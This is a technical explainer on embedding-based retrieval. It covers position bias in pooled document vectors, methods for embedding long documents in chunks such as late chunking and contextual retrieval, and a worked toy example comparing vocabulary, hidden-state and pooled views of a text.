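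Lee and colleagues cut off the end of any text that was too long for a model, which could inflate the effect of insertions. An insertion at the beginning of such a text would also push some of the original content past the cutoff, whereas one at the end would be partly or completely cut off and so change very little.

They also approximated each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors, which explained 87.6% of the variance on average. Earlier sentences got larger weights even in shuffled texts, so writers' tendency to put important content first can't fully explain the pattern. But the correlation between position and weight in the shuffled texts was only between −0.08 and −0.13, so a straight-line trend with position explains less than 2% of the variation in the weights. The bias is therefore small for a typical sentence, though it could be larger for the first few.

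For search, the practical question is how often a system misses an answer because of where it is. A 2025 retrieval study gave OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73 for the beginning, middle and end of a text. The position sensitivity index, which Yu and colleagues also use, summarises such scores:

PSI = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

Here the PSI is 1 − 0.73/0.87 = 0.16. A model with uniformly low scores can also have a low PSI, so the average score should appear next to it.

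### Is the bias built in?

Yu and colleagues tested this by controlling where answers appeared in the training data. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write queries that could be answered from only one of the thirds. Three rerankers (models that read a query and a text together) then scored each third against the query, and a query stayed in the data only if all three scored the intended third clearly higher than the others. They trained each of the eight models four times on about 41,000 examples, with the answers at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or equally often in all three.

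In every model, the bias matched where the answers appeared in the training data. It was measured with nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the right document is nearer the top of the first ten results. For answers in the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 when its training answers came from the beginning and 0.415 when they came from the end. For answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. Even a TinyLlama without any position encoding developed these biases, presumably because the causal mask and last-token pooling give it some information about position. ModernBERT's bias also matched its training data, whether it was trained with first-token, mean, maximum or last-token pooling.

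Balanced training data gave the lowest PSI for every model, 56% to 87% lower than the worst of the three skewed versions. This is a flattering comparison, but the reduction was still large against the least biased skewed version, at 39% to 76% on the main test of short passages.

Standard benchmarks may hide the problem or even give higher scores to models that have it. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose evidence is mostly near the beginning of documents, models trained on early answers scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.357 for those with balanced training. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, models with balanced training scored higher, with 0.393 compared with 0.351.

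This is strong evidence that training data can set the direction of the bias, but the models were already slightly biased before this training, the bidirectional ones towards early text and the causal ones towards late text. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that separates the effects of position and length, tested ten existing models. Most favoured the beginning but some favoured the end, and the bias grew with document length. We therefore can't assume that a particular model favours the beginning, or that a bias measured on short texts will stay the same on long ones.

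### Shuffled Wikipedia articles

Comparing parts of an ordinary document can't show whether the opening really is more representative. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and repeating the measurement with every possible order. Each article appears equally often in each position, so differences between positions can't come from the articles' content. Each article had 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the joined documents had up to 8,192. The articles were in English, Chinese, German, Italian, Korean and Hindi.

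They tested two multilingual embedding models, mGTE, which uses first-token pooling, and jina-embeddings-v3, which uses mean pooling. For each article they computed the cosine similarity between its standalone vector and the vector of the whole document. A model is fair by their definition if the expected similarity is the same in every place. They estimated the differences with the regression

similarity = β₀ + β₂[place 2] + β₃[place 3] + …

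where β₀ is the average for the first place and each bracket is 1 for an article in that place and 0 otherwise. Adding the coefficients gives these average similarities for documents of three articles:

| Model and languages | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, all English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, all German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| mGTE, German then English | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
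| jina-v3, all English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, all German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In mGTE, the German document's vector is almost the same as its first article's vector. Italian, Korean and Hindi gave similar results, while the Chinese result was closer to the English one. If the three articles' vectors were perpendicular and contributed equally, each would have a similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 to the document's vector.

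In longer documents, the pattern depends on the model. With six German articles, mGTE's similarities are 0.66, 0.44, 0.48, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.56, so the fifth article's similarity is almost as high as the first's. In jina-v3, they fall steadily from 0.65 to 0.32. The samples of long documents also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. For example, the 1,080 five-article documents in each language setting came from only nine sets of articles, each arranged in all 120 possible orders.

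#### Language

Later articles in English keep a high similarity even when the first article is in another language. When one Korean article is followed by three English ones, mGTE's similarities are between 0.62 and 0.66 in all four positions. Schuhmacher and colleagues conclude that the models favour English and that mGTE also favours Chinese.

This conclusion would be safer if we also compared each document's vector with articles in the same language that are not in the document. Only a similarity above that baseline shows that an article has contributed. Suppose any two English articles have a similarity of 0.6, but any two German ones only 0.4. A document vector that copied the first of its three articles would have similarities to them of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 in English and 1, 0.4 and 0.4 in German, although it ignored the later articles in both languages.

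#### Articles in context

Mean pooling also makes it possible to test how the surrounding document affects an article's vector. Schuhmacher and colleagues ran the whole document through jina-v3, averaged the final states of each article separately (known as late chunking) and compared the result with the article's standalone vector. The first article stayed closest to its standalone vector, and later ones diverged more and more. English and Chinese articles changed less than the others.

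In a normal document, such a change could help, for instance if an earlier section explains what "the company" refers to. Here the articles are unrelated, so most of the change is probably interference. A later article therefore has two disadvantages in jina-v3: other articles have changed its states, and the whole document's vector resembles it less.

#### Attention and calibration

To look for a cause, they measured how much attention mGTE's pooling token gives to each 128-token block of a document in the last six layers. The first block received the most. This is consistent with the first article's advantage, though the attention and similarity patterns agree only in part.

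They then changed the attention, which is a better test of cause than measuring it. Their calibration gives every block the same total weight and keeps the proportions within each block. If three blocks have total weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each gets 1/3 instead. A token with a weight of 0.10 then changes to 0.10 × (1/3)/0.5 = 0.067 in the first block, or 0.10 × (1/3)/0.2 = 0.167 in the last. The method needs no training and only two runs of the model.

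Calibration lowered the first article's similarity and raised that of later ones, which is good evidence that the pooling token's attention helps cause the bias. When a German article came before English ones, the later articles even ended up with higher similarities than the first. The later articles' similarities could also have risen because calibration made all vectors more alike, so Schuhmacher and colleagues repeated the test with calibrated document vectors and uncalibrated article vectors. The similarities of later articles stayed about the same or rose, which they take as a sign that the calibrated vectors had kept their meaning.

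They tested calibration mainly on mGTE, and neither model in the study is causal. They also acknowledge that cosine similarity is only a stand-in for how much an article contributes, and that they did not evaluate whether calibrated vectors improve search. The method suits a newspaper page with unrelated articles, but equal attention to every block could make the vector worse for a report that opens with a good summary.

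### Long texts and the limits of one vector

Even without any position bias, long texts tend to have similar means. Suppose every token's vector has a squared length of 1, of which 0.5 comes from a direction that all tokens share, 0.05 from the document's topic and 0.45 from unrelated variation. Averaging T tokens leaves the first two parts as they are and divides the last by T. For two documents on unrelated topics, the cosine is then

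0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45/T)

This is 0.5 for single tokens, 0.84 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.91 for texts of 4,000. Without the topic part it would approach 1, and all long texts would collapse onto nearly the same direction. Subtracting the shared part solves much of the problem. Two texts on the same topic then have a cosine of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45/T)

which is 0.53 for 10 tokens and 0.998 for 4,000. Contrastive training can do something similar by pushing unrelated texts apart. But the calculation assumes that a document has one topic throughout, and a long document often has several.

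If a document consists of n equal parts with perpendicular vectors, the mean of those vectors has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each. A document that is half about beekeeping and half about taxes therefore has a similarity of 0.71 with a query that matches the beekeeping half perfectly, so a vaguer text about insects with a similarity of 0.8 would rank above it. With six parts, the similarity drops to 0.41. The document vector can move closer to one part only by moving away from the others, so no pooling method can represent all of them well.

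Using a single vector per document also limits which documents a query can retrieve together. If ten documents are represented by two-coordinate vectors arranged around a circle, the two closest to any query are always neighbours, so only 10 of the 45 possible pairs can be the top two results. When the answer to a question lies in two documents that aren't neighbours, no query vector can return those two as the top results.

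More dimensions help a great deal, but precision then becomes a problem. In four dimensions, we can give the document at angle t the vector

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) / √2

and every pair can then be the top two for some query, however many documents there are. With 1,000 evenly spaced documents, the query (0, 0, 1, 0) picks out the ones at opposite ends of the circle with a score of 0.70711. Their neighbours score 0.70705. Rounding to bfloat16 would erase this difference. Real embedding models have many more dimensions, but their vectors also have to result from training on texts, and nobody can place them by hand to suit every query.

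Methods that compare more than one vector avoid some of these limits. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that rerankers and BM25, a traditional word-matching method, are robust to where the answer appears. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, is still biased by position. Keeping the token vectors therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, perhaps because context has already changed them.

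### Maps of document collections

To draw a map of a collection, we embed every document with the same model, scale the vectors to length one and project them with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. We can colour each point by date, source or author, and label a cluster with words that are much more common in it than in the rest of the collection. Pooling works best for this kind of overview, which doesn't depend on any particular sentence. For example, a map of 10,000 news articles can show which subjects they cover, which articles are near-duplicates and whether two newspapers write about different things.

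The projection can add false clusters and gaps, as with any other vectors, and pooling adds errors of its own:

- **Cut-off text.** With BERT's 512-token limit, a map would show only the openings of long reports. The share of each document that the model actually read should accompany the map.
- **Repeated openings.** If a model favours the beginning, documents that start with the same legal notice or newspaper header may form a cluster whatever they are about. Removing this text before embedding is the obvious precaution.
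- **Length.** Averages of short texts are noisier, so the same topic may form a tight cluster of long documents with short ones scattered around it. Colouring the dots by length makes this visible.
- **Language.** In a mixed collection, languages may separate more clearly than topics do, and a document in two languages may lie nearer to one of them regardless of its content.

To test a map for position bias, we can move the first quarter of every document to the end, embed the documents again and compare each one's nearest neighbours before and after, using the original vectors rather than positions on the map. If an average of 12 of 15 neighbours stay the same, the map depends mostly on what the documents contain, but if only 5 do, it depends heavily on what comes first. Moving text can also make a document less coherent, so a fair comparison needs a second version that moves a quarter from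 the middle to the end and leaves the opening in place.

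## Chunk vectors for long documents

A single vector can't represent a long document well if the document covers several subjects, and it doesn't show where in the document each subject appears. Search systems therefore usually divide long documents into chunks of up to a few hundred tokens and compute a vector for each. But a chunk can be hard to interpret without the rest of its document.

A report of 8,192 tokens might be split into 16 chunks of 512. Chunk 12, which runs from token 5,633 to token 6,144, contains the statement that the company's revenue grew by 3%. The company's name, ACME, appears only in chunk 1. A search for ACME's revenue growth should return chunk 12, but the name is more than 5,000 tokens earlier. The four common ways to represent the chunks differ in whether the name can affect what the system stores for chunk 12.

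### Encoding each chunk alone

The simplest method runs the embedding model 16 times, once per chunk, and stores 16 vectors. Tokens can attend only to tokens in the same 512-token chunk, so replacing "ACME" with another name in chunk 1 would not change the vector of chunk 12. A search for revenue growth may still find chunk 12, but its vector doesn't distinguish it from a similar passage in another company's report.

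Developers often let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence cut off at a boundary appears whole in one of them. With an overlap of 50 tokens, chunk 12 also contains the last 50 tokens of chunk 11, but nothing from chunk 1. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) tested how much boundaries matter by moving them in steps of 50 tokens around a target sentence. In the worst case, when the sentence was at the end of its chunk, the chunk dropped one place on average in a ranking by similarity to that sentence.

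### Adding explanatory text

Another approach adds the missing context to the chunk. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes how a language model reads the whole document and one chunk, then writes 50 to 100 tokens that explain where the chunk fits in the document. The system puts this text in front of the chunk and encodes the two together. For chunk 12, the model might write that the passage comes from ACME's second-quarter report.

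The name can now affect the vector, but only if the language model includes it in the added text. We can check this by reading that text, which is an advantage over methods that transfer context inside the embedding model. The system still stores 16 vectors, and usually the added text too.

Anthropic measured how often relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks, averaged over code, fiction and scientific papers. Adding context to each chunk before embedding reduced this failure rate from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding a BM25 word index of the same enriched text reduced it to 2.9%, and also adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%. Only the drop to 3.7% comes from changing the vectors. These are Anthropic's own results for its best embedding configuration. The estimated cost of adding context was $1.02 per million document tokens, or roughly one cent for our report.

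### Late chunking

Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, changed the order of the steps. They first run the embedding model over the whole document, which gives a hidden state hₜ for each token, and only then average the states within each chunk:

eᵢ = (1/|cᵢ|) Σ hₜ, for all tokens t in chunk cᵢ

Here |cᵢ| is the number of tokens in the chunk. The method needs no extra training and still stores 16 vectors. Some months earlier, *BGE Landmark Embedding* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a specially trained model for encoding small units inside their full context.

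In our example, "company" in chunk 12 can attend to "ACME" in chunk 1, so the name can change the state of "company" and therefore the chunk's average. With a bidirectional model, chunks 13 to 16 can affect chunk 12 too. However, if "ACME" receives almost no attention weight, it hardly changes the chunk's vector.

Günther and colleagues compared three sentences from the Wikipedia article on Berlin with the word "Berlin". The sentence that contains the word had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with or without late chunking. Late chunking raised the similarity from 0.71 to 0.82 for a sentence that begins with "Its", and from 0.75 to 0.85 for one about "the city". This suggests that information from the name had reached the vectors of both sentences, but the comparison has no control, such as the similarity to "Hamburg". If that rose just as much, late chunking might only have added that the text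 is about a German city.

They also tested three embedding models on four retrieval datasets. The average nDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points, for example from 52.2 to 54.0 with chunks of 256 tokens. The advantage was greatest for small chunks, which lack the most context. With large chunks, encoding each one alone worked better on some reading-comprehension tasks.

### Keeping every token vector

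Late interaction skips pooling. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) traces it to ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia introduced in 2020 as a compromise between single vectors and models that read the query and document together. The system stores a vector for every token, then scores a chunk c against the query's token vectors q₁, q₂, … as follows:

score = Σᵢ max (qᵢ · hₜ), with the maximum over all tokens t in c

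Only the best match for each query token thus counts towards the score. For example, if the query tokens "ACME", "revenue" and "growth" have best matches of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 in chunk 12, that chunk scores 2.0. If their best matches in chunk 1 are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.3, it scores 1.65. If we score the whole document at once, "ACME" can match chunk 1 while the other words match chunk 12, for a score of 2.65. The document therefore ranks highly even if the name had no effect on chunk 12's vectors, but the document's score doesn't help us pick out chunk 12.

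The name can affect the token vectors of chunk 12 if the model processed the whole document in one run, but not if it processed each chunk separately.

Our report now needs 8,192 vectors, 512 times as many as before. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) notes that the extra storage and slower search can be a concern in practice. *Query-Aware Token Budgeting for Efficient Late-Interaction Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) lists ways to reduce the burden, such as compressing vectors, dropping unimportant tokens and merging word pieces into whole words.

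| Method | Text that can affect chunk 12 | Can the name reach it? | Stored for the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chunk alone | its own 512 tokens | no | 16 vectors |
| Added text | its own tokens and the added text | if the language model mentions it | 16 vectors and usually the added text |
| Late chunking | all 8,192 tokens | yes, through attention | 16 vectors |
| Late interaction | whatever the model read in the same run | only if the model read chunk 1 too | 8,192 vectors |

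### Testing whether the name arrives

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced ConTEB, a benchmark of eight tasks in which context should help find the right chunk. Two of them, Football and Geography, closely resemble our example. A language model rewrote their Wikipedia texts so that only the first chunk names the subject, while every query contains the name. The Insurance task uses a single document about EU countries, which often names a country only in a section title.

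The paper also proposes a training method, InSeNT, for models that use late chunking. Its loss has two parts:

L = λ L(same document) + (1 − λ) L(other documents)

Both parts of the loss reward high similarity between a query and the right chunk. L(other documents) compares that chunk with chunks from other documents, so the model benefits from spreading information that identifies the document, such as the name, across its chunks. L(same document) compares the chunk with the other chunks in its document, which rewards information specific to that chunk. If all 16 chunk vectors of our report were identical, L(same document) would be ln 16 = 2.77, no better than guessing. The researchers set λ to 0.1 and trained on 9,881 long documents.

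These are the nDCG@10 scores for embedding models based on ModernBERT, again out of 100:

| Method | Football | Geography | Insurance | Covid-QA | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chunk alone | 19.1 | 56.2 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Late chunking | 54.6 | 89.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 61.0 |
| Added text | 53.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 72.4 |
| Late chunking with InSeNT | 63.9 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 75.6 |

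The Football and Geography results are good evidence that late chunking can carry a name into later chunks, though the distances are short. Football documents average about 1,600 tokens and Geography documents about 490, so a typical Geography document would fit into one chunk of our report. Insurance is a single document but has a large effect on the averages. Without it, they are 57.6, 63.9, 68.4 and 72.1, so the order stays the same but the difference between the lowest and the highest shrinks from 23.6 to 14.5 points.

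On Covid-QA, late chunking lowered the score by more than 20 points. Queries in this dataset often match a chunk through technical medical terms, so the surrounding text mostly adds noise. Late chunking did not help ColBERT-style models either, as their average score went from 59.4 to 59.1. The paper suggests that these models learn very local features because their token vectors are never pooled. With InSeNT training, their average rose to 70.6.

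Training on the same data without context lowered the score from 52.0 to 50.1, so the data alone can't explain InSeNT's gains. Joining similar but independent short texts into artificial long documents didn't work well either, presumably because it taught the model to ignore neighbouring chunks.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, could not reproduce the InSeNT results with ModernBERT, although they did reproduce those for added text. They also point out that the benchmark never shows that its queries need the surrounding context, since a chunk may fail to answer a query simply because the query is vague. Adding text took about 120 times as long per document as InSeNT, but they question this comparison because it leaves out InSeNT's training and because a stable collection needs the added text only once.

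### When late chunking doesn't help

Context that helps identify a document may not help find a passage within it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, using four embedding models and six ways of dividing text. For searches across a collection, late chunking improved every model's average score, by 2.8% to 6.4%. The largest gains came from chunks that each contained one isolated fact, though their scores had started very low. Scores barely changed when the chunks were paragraphs. Many of the documents probably have only one paragraph, and late chunking is identical to embedding chunks separately when a document has only one chunk.

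They then searched for passages inside single books, using 3,000 questions about 100 literary works. Late chunking lowered the models' average scores by 3.8%, 5.2%, 29.8% and 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues say it did worse in every configuration, but their detailed results include three small exceptions out of 24.

They attribute this to the chunk vectors taking on the themes of the whole book and becoming harder to tell apart. They did not test this directly, but a small example in Günther and colleagues' paper fits it. It compares a question about ACME's revenue growth with five sentences from a made-up financial report. When the model encoded each sentence alone, the similarities ranged from 0.52 to 0.85, and the correct sentence came second with 0.63. With late chunking it came first, but by only 0.009, and all five similarities were between 0.80 and 0.85.

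*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to our example. It used 512-token chunks with an overlap of 25 and measured how often the right document was among the first 100 results. Late chunking scored lower than encoding each chunk alone in all 12 combinations of model and collection that the paper lists. The gap was sometimes tiny, such as 98.71% against 98.82%, but it reached 8.73 percentage points (48.00% against 56.73%) for a Qwen model searching a million documents.

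This conflicts with the gains that Zhou and colleagues found for searches across a collection. One reason may be that the chunks were larger and so needed less outside context. Another may be that the Qwen and Snowflake models were not trained with mean pooling, so averages of their token states may be poor representations. However, Google's embedding model Gemma uses mean pooling and still did worse, scoring 50.54% compared with 57.09% on the same million documents.

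Caspari and colleagues also found that adding text written by a language model rarely improved on plain chunks, whereas adding just the document's title took little compute and was competitive. If the title of our report contains "ACME", adding it to chunk 12 may be enough.

### Paths and similarity matrices

One natural way to draw the chunks of one document is as a path. We scale the 16 vectors to length one, project them to two dimensions with PCA and connect the points in reading order. A long step suggests a change of subject, and a path that comes back to an earlier area suggests a return to an earlier subject. As with any projection, we should check long and short steps against the full vectors.

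A similarity matrix avoids the projection. The cell in row i and column j shows

Sᵢⱼ = cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the vector of chunk i. Our report has 120 different pairs. A bright square on the diagonal, say from chunk 5 to chunk 8, suggests a section on one subject. A bright cell far from the diagonal, such as row 2 and column 14, suggests that a late chunk returns to an early topic. The colour scale needs a fixed range. If similarities lie between 0.80 and 0.85, software that stretches the colours to fit can make tiny differences look dramatic.

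#### Size and boundaries

Larger chunks average over more tokens, so their vectors are less noisy. If a document stays on one topic, larger chunks are more alike and the path is more compact. If a chunk contains several topics, the average blurs them.

Suppose our report changes subject after token 2,816, exactly halfway through chunk 6. If the vectors of the two subjects are perpendicular and of equal length, chunk 6 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The path passes through a midpoint, so the change looks gradual. If we move all the chunk boundaries by 256 tokens, the midpoint disappears and the path jumps directly from one subject to the other.

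Some methods choose chunk boundaries by comparing neighbouring sentences. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) tested 36 chunking strategies and found that those that follow a document's structure or adapt to its content often beat fixed-size chunking in search. But if the software starts a new chunk wherever the similarity between sentences drops, that rule partly creates the sharp steps between chunks in a plot.

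The first and last chunks may also stand out because they include extra tokens. Günther and colleagues include the model's special start token in the first chunk's average and the end token in the last. For two of their models, the first chunk also contains an instruction that distinguishes documents from queries.

#### Why a path can look smooth

Overlap alone can produce a smooth path. Suppose the vectors of all 8,192 tokens have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, so the text has no continuity at all. If chunks of 512 tokens overlap by half, there are 31 chunks, and neighbours share 256 tokens. The cosine similarity of neighbours is

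256 / 512 = 0.5

and that of every other pair is 0. The matrix shows a clear band beside the diagonal. PCA draws a smooth loop whose ends lie close together, as if the document had gradually returned to its opening. The plot keeps only about 14% of the variance, which is the main sign that something is wrong. With an overlap of 50 tokens, the similarity of neighbours would be about 0.1 and the effect much weaker.

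Late chunking can have the same effect without any overlap. Suppose 16 chunks on unrelated subjects have perpendicular vectors of length one when we encode them alone. If attention adds 30% of each neighbour's vector to every chunk, the similarity of two adjacent chunks away from the ends becomes

(0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 2 × 0.3²) = 0.51

and that of chunks two places apart becomes 0.08. The path now seems to show one subject leading into the next, although the text changes subject at every boundary. When Schuhmacher and colleagues applied late chunking to unrelated Wikipedia articles, the later articles did move away from their standalone vectors.

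Context that adds the same vector to every chunk, as the name "ACME" might, raises all the similarities but doesn't change the shape of the path, because PCA subtracts the average. Added text can have the same effect, since all 16 explanations may begin by describing the same report. An evenly bright matrix may therefore show only that the chunks share a document.

To find out where the smoothness comes from, we can first encode non-overlapping chunks separately. Any continuity that remains comes from the chunks' own words. If the path becomes smooth only with late chunking, the likely cause is context from other chunks.

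A further test is to shuffle the chunks and apply late chunking again. If chunks 3 and 14 become more alike when we put them side by side, attention has mixed them. We also need a number for smoothness, such as

(average distance between adjacent chunks) / (average distance between all pairs)

measured on the full vectors. A value near 1 means that neighbours are no more alike than other chunks. The overlapping chunks of unrelated tokens would score 0.72, so a score below 1 is not enough to show that a topic develops continuously.

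### What the chunk view hides

Like any pooled vector, a chunk vector doesn't show the order of its tokens. Late interaction keeps the tokens separate, but its score doesn't use their order either, because it matches each query token with the most similar token anywhere in the chunk.

A chunk's vector also doesn't show which distant text influenced it. If late chunking makes chunk 12 more similar to "ACME", the change may come from the name in chunk 1 or from details in other chunks that the model associates with the company. As with a vector for a whole text, we can find the source by replacing the other chunks one at a time, which takes 15 more runs for our report.

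Text outside the model's window cannot affect a vector. Our report just fits a window of 8,192 tokens, if we ignore the special tokens. For longer texts, Günther and colleagues use several overlapping windows. With an overlap of 512 tokens, the second window would start at token 7,681. The name "ACME" could not affect any chunk after token 8,192, because the model processes the overlapping tokens again without the earlier text.

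*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* reports that, on documents of about 25,000 tokens, the InSeNT model scored 43.1 when given each document whole and 25.4 when given overlapping windows. The underlying ModernBERT model was trained on at most 8,192 tokens. The test had only 36 queries, so this is weak evidence that models can handle much longer texts than those they were trained on.

Adding explanatory text avoids the embedding model's limit if the language model's context window is long enough. Jalocha and Michelsen tested this approach on Danish and Polish legal documents of at least 32,000 tokens, with queries that depend on a cross-reference to another passage. At best, the right chunk was among the first ten results for 55% of the Danish queries and 59% of the Polish ones. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the language model that generated the explanatory text.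 Even when the search found the right chunk, the passage that chunk referred to often ranked higher, as chunk 1 of our report might rank above chunk 12 because chunk 1 contains the name.

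## A worked comparison of the three views on one document

The vocabulary table, the hidden states and the pooled vector can lead to different conclusions about the same text. We can see why by calculating all three by hand for an invented document whose vectors have only three coordinates.

The document has n tokens. It opens with a cue, either "river" or "money", continues with n − 2 copies of a filler token and ends with "bank". The input vectors are

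river = (1, 0, 0), money = (−1, 0, 0), filler = (0, 0, 1), bank = (0, 1, 0)

Only the first coordinate distinguishes the two subjects, and "bank" starts with a zero there. The model has one attention layer, which adds its output to its input:

hᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the input vector at position i and aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. We choose the weights ourselves. The cue and the filler each attend only to their own position, which doubles the cue's vector to (2, 0, 0) for "river" or (−2, 0, 0) for "money", and the filler's to (0, 0, 2).

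### Three answers about "bank"

In the vocabulary view, "bank" has the row (0, 1, 0) in both versions, so the distance between them is 0 at any length.

The hidden state depends on where "bank" attends. With focused attention, it gives 0.8 of its weight to the cue and 0.2 to itself, so its state is

(0, 1, 0) + 0.8 × (±1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 0) = (±0.8, 1.2, 0)

The states in the two versions are 1.6 apart. The filler gets no weight, so it makes no difference whether there are 8 filler tokens or 998. With uniform attention, every token gets a weight of 1/n and the state is

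(±1/n, 1 + 1/n, (n − 2)/n)

The distance is then 2/n, which is 0.2 for 10 tokens and 0.002 for 1,000.

Suppose we fit one PCA to all the states from both 1,000-token versions. With focused attention, the plot keeps 95% of the variance. All 1,996 filler dots lie at a single point, and the two "bank" dots appear at their true distance of 1.6 because the second axis is exactly the river–money direction. With uniform attention, the "bank" dots are 0.002 apart on an axis four units long, or half a pixel if that axis is drawn 1,000 pixels wide.

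For the pooled view, we average all the states. With focused attention, the mean points along

(±2.8, 1.2, 2(n − 2))

and the cosine similarity between the two versions is

(4(n − 2)² + 1.2² − 2.8²) / (4(n − 2)² + 1.2² + 2.8²)

This is about 0.941 for 10 tokens and 0.999996 for 1,000. The sums of the states differ by 5.6 along the first coordinate. The cue's own state contributes 4 of this (71%), and "bank" contributes the other 1.6.

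Now suppose that "bank" attends only to itself. The two pooled vectors still differ because the cue is still in the text.

| What we compare in the two versions | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "bank", distance | 0 | 0 |
| State of "bank", focused attention, distance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| State of "bank", uniform attention, distance | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Mean vector, focused attention, cosine | 0.941 | 0.999996 |
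| Mean vector, uniform attention, cosine | 0.969 | 0.999998 |
| Mean vector, "bank" ignores the cue, cosine | 0.970 | 0.999998 |

A difference between the pooled vectors therefore shows that the cue is present, but not that it affected the vector for "bank". A chunk vector that leaves out the cue can show whether it did. If we use late chunking and average only the last 100 tokens, the vectors for the two versions are 1.6/100 = 0.016 apart with focused attention, and identical if the cue has no effect on "bank".

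### Can attention stay focused?

A weight of 0.8 at any length is a generous assumption, since softmax attention can't stay sharp as a text grows. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out on larger sets.

How fast this happens depends on δ, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. In a text of n tokens, the largest weight one token can get is e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1), as in the earlier example with a gap of 5 points. When Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 7B, δ averaged 5.82 across the heads. A head with that spread can give the cue a weight of 0.8 only in texts of up to about 85 tokens, and at most 0.25 in a text of 1,000 tokens. The widest spread was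 much larger, at 32.74 in Gemma 7B and 14.78 in Gemma 2B. Even a spread of 14.78 allows a weight of 0.8 at 650,000 tokens, so some heads could stay focused on a distant cue even though the average head could not.

Softmax also never gives the filler a weight of exactly zero, as our focused case requires. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with α-entmax, a family of functions that can. For α = 2, the weight of a token with score z is

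max(0, z − τ)

where τ is whatever threshold makes the weights sum to one. Give the cue a score of 1, "bank" 0.4 and each filler token 0. The threshold is 0.2, and the weights are exactly 0.8, 0.2 and 0 however much filler there is. With the same scores, softmax would give the cue 0.27% of the weight in a 1,000-token text.

One of their tests compared the final states of a text and a version one token longer. With softmax, the difference shrank quickly towards zero as the texts got longer, but with α-entmax it remained clear up to 128,000 tokens. They also warn that a fixed α can make the model ignore too much when many tokens matter.

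### What the toy model leaves out

Our layer has no feed-forward step or normalisation. A feed-forward step could amplify the ±0.8 in the state of "bank", combine it with other coordinates or cancel it. Normalising the two focused states to length one would reduce the distance between them from 1.6 to 1.11.

We also set the attention weights by hand. In a trained model, they depend on the vectors, so changing "river" to "money" could change how much attention the cue gets. In our example, the cue is the first token, which often acts as an attention sink, so an attention map could show 0.8 on the cue although almost none of its content reaches "bank". A real test should put other text before the cue.

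Finally, the example has only one layer, in which the filler attends only to itself, so the filler states can't pick up the cue. If each filler state in a 1,000-token text shifted by just ±0.01 along the first coordinate, depending on the cue, the filler would add about 20 to the difference between the sums, far more than the 5.6 from the cue and "bank". The 71% is therefore specific to this example.

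### Which view for which question?

The vocabulary view can't be used to answer any of the questions below, because its rows don't depend on the document. It can still show, for instance, that a product name is a poorly trained token.

| Question | View | What it shows | What it hides | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sense does a word have here? | hidden states of the word in many sentences | whether uses with the same meaning lie together | which context words caused the grouping | assign senses by the nearest sense average in the full vectors |
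| Does the topic drift? | chunk vectors in reading order | where the subject changes or returns | details mentioned once | encode chunks separately and without overlap |
| Why did a search miss a document? | similarity of the query to the document, chunk and token vectors | the level at which the match disappears | whether wording or position is to blame | move the passage to the beginning and embed again |
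| Does an early instruction still matter late in the text? | hidden states at late positions, before and after an edit | whether the instruction affects them | whether the output depends on that effect | run the distant-edit test and compare the outputs |

#### Word sense

*LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that plots scores of contextualisation for every layer of six models. One score compares a token's state with its layer 0 vector, and a low similarity counts as strong contextualisation. Our example shows how this could mislead. In the 1,000-token text, the state of "bank" has a similarity of 0.83 with its input vector under focused attention and 0.71 under uniform attention. By this score, the uniform state is more contextualised, but it has moved towards the filler and hardly differs between "river" and "money".

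Self-similarity, which they also include, measures this correctly. The two states of "bank" have a cosine of 0.38 with focused attention and 0.999999 with uniform attention. To find out what context has contributed to a word's state, we have to vary the context we care about.

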